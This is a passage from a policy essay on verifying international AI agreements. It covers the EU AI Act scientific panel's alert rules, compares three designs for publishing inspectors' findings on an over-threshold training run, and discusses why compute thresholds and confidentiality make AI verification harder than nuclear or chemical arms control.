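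*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members for an alert. With 60 members that means 31 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Members can start preparing an alert without a request from the Commission, and no government can veto one. The Commission only has to inform the member states' board before following up an alert, according to the Act's text on ai-act-law.eu.

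The Commission then "may" demand documents, test the model or request changes from the developer, but it does not have to. The panel also depends on the Commission for evidence. If a third of the members want information from a company, they can ask the AI Office to request it, and the office can refuse, for example because it fears a leak. The Commission appoints the experts and helps to run their secretariat. It must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations without undue delay, except where they would reveal trade secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests, a term that could be read broadly.

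"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, which is appropriate because the experts' alert only starts an inquiry. They do not have to show that a company broke the law, and a mistaken alert causes the company only some paperwork. The Commission establishes the facts, decides whether there was a breach and chooses the response. An international agreement designed this way would resemble an IAEA whose inspectors could only raise suspicions, with a single powerful executive deciding everything else. The EU can do this because its member states have already given the Commission such powers, and because companies have no vote in EU decisions. No international body has a comparable executive that could be trusted to judge the United States or China.

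No alert appears to have become public by early December 2026, though one could exist, because the panel sends alerts and their evidence to the AI Office through a secure interface. The system has also had little time to work. In mid-2025 the Commission planned to rely on alerts during the year before its enforcement powers began, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. But it did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for ten of those twelve months. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel first met in person on 23 November.

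The Commission gained the power to demand access to the most capable models on 2 August 2026, when its evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can also question companies without an alert, and in November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If the panel sent a steady stream of alerts, the Commission might struggle to investigate them.

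### One run under three designs

None of these proposals sets a timetable for publishing a finding, but one case can illustrate the three possible rules. Suppose inspectors visit the data centre with 50,000 chips and estimate that it trained an unregistered model with 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, above the limit of 10²⁴. The host state sits on the council. The inspectors leave on day 0 and finish their draft on day 10.

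Under automatic publication, every party to the agreement receives the draft on day 10. The host state has until day 25 to reply, and on day 30 the public can read the estimate, the margin of error, the 74 per cent probability of a breach and the reply. No vote can stop publication. The host can best influence the report before the inspectors leave, by withholding logs to make the estimate less certain. The burden of the rule falls on honest states. If the run was legal, as it would be in about one case in four, the host will have spent weeks denying a breach it did not commit.

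Expert authority with a right of reply lets the inspectors correct an overestimate before anyone uses it to accuse the host in public. Only the host receives the draft on day 10. Suppose the host shows that a fifth of the operations went into a test that crashed and contributed nothing to the model, and that the treaty's counting rules exclude such tests. The estimate falls to 1.04 × 10²⁴, and the chance that the run exceeded the limit falls from 74 to 54 per cent. The head of the monitoring body can then order another inspection, settle the matter quietly or publish.

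But the other parties don't know that the head is making this choice. If no report appears, they can't tell whether the host had a good answer or strong influence over the head. The head could reduce suspicion by publishing each year how many drafts went to host states and how many of those led to no report. With only a handful of cases a year, though, people might guess which states were involved.

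Under council consensus, all members, including the host, receive the draft on day 10. The host objects to publication or asks for more time at every meeting. The other members know what the inspectors found, but the remaining parties and the public learn nothing officially. A rival on the council could announce the estimate, but it would then appear to be one government's accusation against another, although independent inspectors had made it.

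| Design | What becomes known | To whom, and when | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic publication | The estimate, its margin of error, the 74% probability and the host's reply | All parties on day 10, the public on day 30 | Nobody, once the inspectors have left |
| Expert authority with a right of reply | Whatever the head considers sound, with the host's reply | The host on day 10, everyone else when the head decides | The head, and anyone who can put pressure on the head |
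| Council consensus | Officially nothing, if the host objects | Council members on day 10, others only through a leak or a rival's statement | Any member of the council, including the host |

The MIRI draft comes closest to council consensus, but it would let the rival see the raw data before the inspectors finish their report and let the director-general publish in an emergency. A training run of 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would hardly count as an emergency, since DeepSeek used about three times as much compute to train R1. Countries without a council seat would therefore probably never hear about the run officially.

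Consensus does little to prevent a confrontation between the two powers, because the state most likely to react already has the evidence. It mainly keeps the finding from countries that might calm the dispute or confirm that the complaint is justified. Automatic publication would inform those countries, but it needs accurate inspectors. Expert authority would best handle an uncertain estimate like this one if the head could resist pressure from a council member.

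A combination would avoid some of these weaknesses. The head could delay the report once, for 30 days, if the host's reply changed the estimate enough to justify another test. Every party would learn of the delay on day 30, and the report would appear on day 60 with both estimates, in this case 74 and 54 per cent, and the reason for the change. The host might still complain about the publicity, but it could hardly claim that the inspectors had ignored its evidence.

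### How AI differs from nuclear and chemical weapons

Speed is the most obvious difference. At 40 per cent of top speed, 50,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours. Under the MIRI draft, the host state would have 36 hours just to acknowledge a question about the run, and 24 hours to let inspectors in once the Council had agreed to send them. Faster checks would help only up to a point, because saving a few hours makes little difference if governments then deliberate for days. Baker and colleagues also estimate that checking declarations ten times as often would cost roughly ten times as much.

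A technical finding will usually come after the model exists. It can lead governments to demand that the developer delete the model, or discourage the next violation, but only a rule that takes effect before or during a training run can stop the run. This is a good argument for letting experts refuse permission or order a short pause without a vote, as in the MIRI draft. A mistaken three-day pause would cost the company money but would not amount to an accusation against its government. The council could then vote on whether to cancel the pause, with that government excluded.

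Attribution will also be different, because it will often begin with a private company. Baker and colleagues suggest a duty to report, since a cloud provider or host government should normally notice a violation on its own chips or territory before foreign inspectors do. If it reports the violation promptly, the blame falls mainly on the developer, whereas silence is evidence that it was involved.

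This would not settle every case, because a government may be careless or lack the skill to notice. But it would give inspectors a question they can answer with dates and records, instead of one about what ministers secretly knew. It would also give governments a reason to expose their own companies. The MIRI draft would require a state that discovered an illegal run to report and halt it.

Companies will also want to protect their models more closely than chemical plants protect most of their processes. A rival that copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would have the product. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that tests of a confidential model reveal as little as possible, ideally only "pass" or "fail". Terabytes of test output could contain the whole model, and even a few kilobytes could reveal a training method.

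The monitoring body could publish the size of a training run, because an estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its margin of error fit in a few bytes. Findings about dangerous capabilities are harder to share, because developers who can read the test questions can train a model to pass them. The monitoring body could publish each set of questions after it stopped using them, but outsiders would then have to wait months to check its judgement.

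The MIRI draft requires everything the technical body receives to go to both Washington and Beijing, which would alarm companies even more than publication. The draft reduces this risk by letting experts examine training code and data on site and by forbidding inspectors to take away storage devices. But anything the body did receive about a European developer would still go to the governments of its two strongest competitors.

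The rules will also go out of date faster than nuclear ones. A kilogram of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1970, but developers need fewer operations each year to train a model of a given ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number falls by two-thirds annually. At that rate, two years after a treaty began, a run of about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that had needed 10²⁴ at the start. An inspector could then correctly report that a run was legal even though the model was more dangerous than any the negotiators had in mind.

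In proposals for international agreements, Scholefield and colleagues found compute thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some of the work they reviewed proposes reviewing the threshold every year, and some proposes revising it every couple of months. Scher and colleagues want to keep thresholds from becoming outdated so quickly by banning research that makes training more efficient, though they admit that such a ban would normally be a bad idea. Under the ban, inspectors would also have to look for much less clearly defined violations.

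Drafters could instead write the decline into the treaty, so that the limit fell to a third of its previous level each year unless the council voted to hold it. A government that wanted looser rules would need a majority, and the experts would not have to ask for stricter ones while a case was pending. The decline could not continue for long, because after four years the limit would be about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, which sixteen H100s could reach in nine days, and inspectors would have to look for violations in ordinary offices. Baker and colleagues accept that no regime can hold back a given capability indefinitely. They would use the inspections to learn what the newest models can do, so that governments have time to prepare before everyone else can build them.
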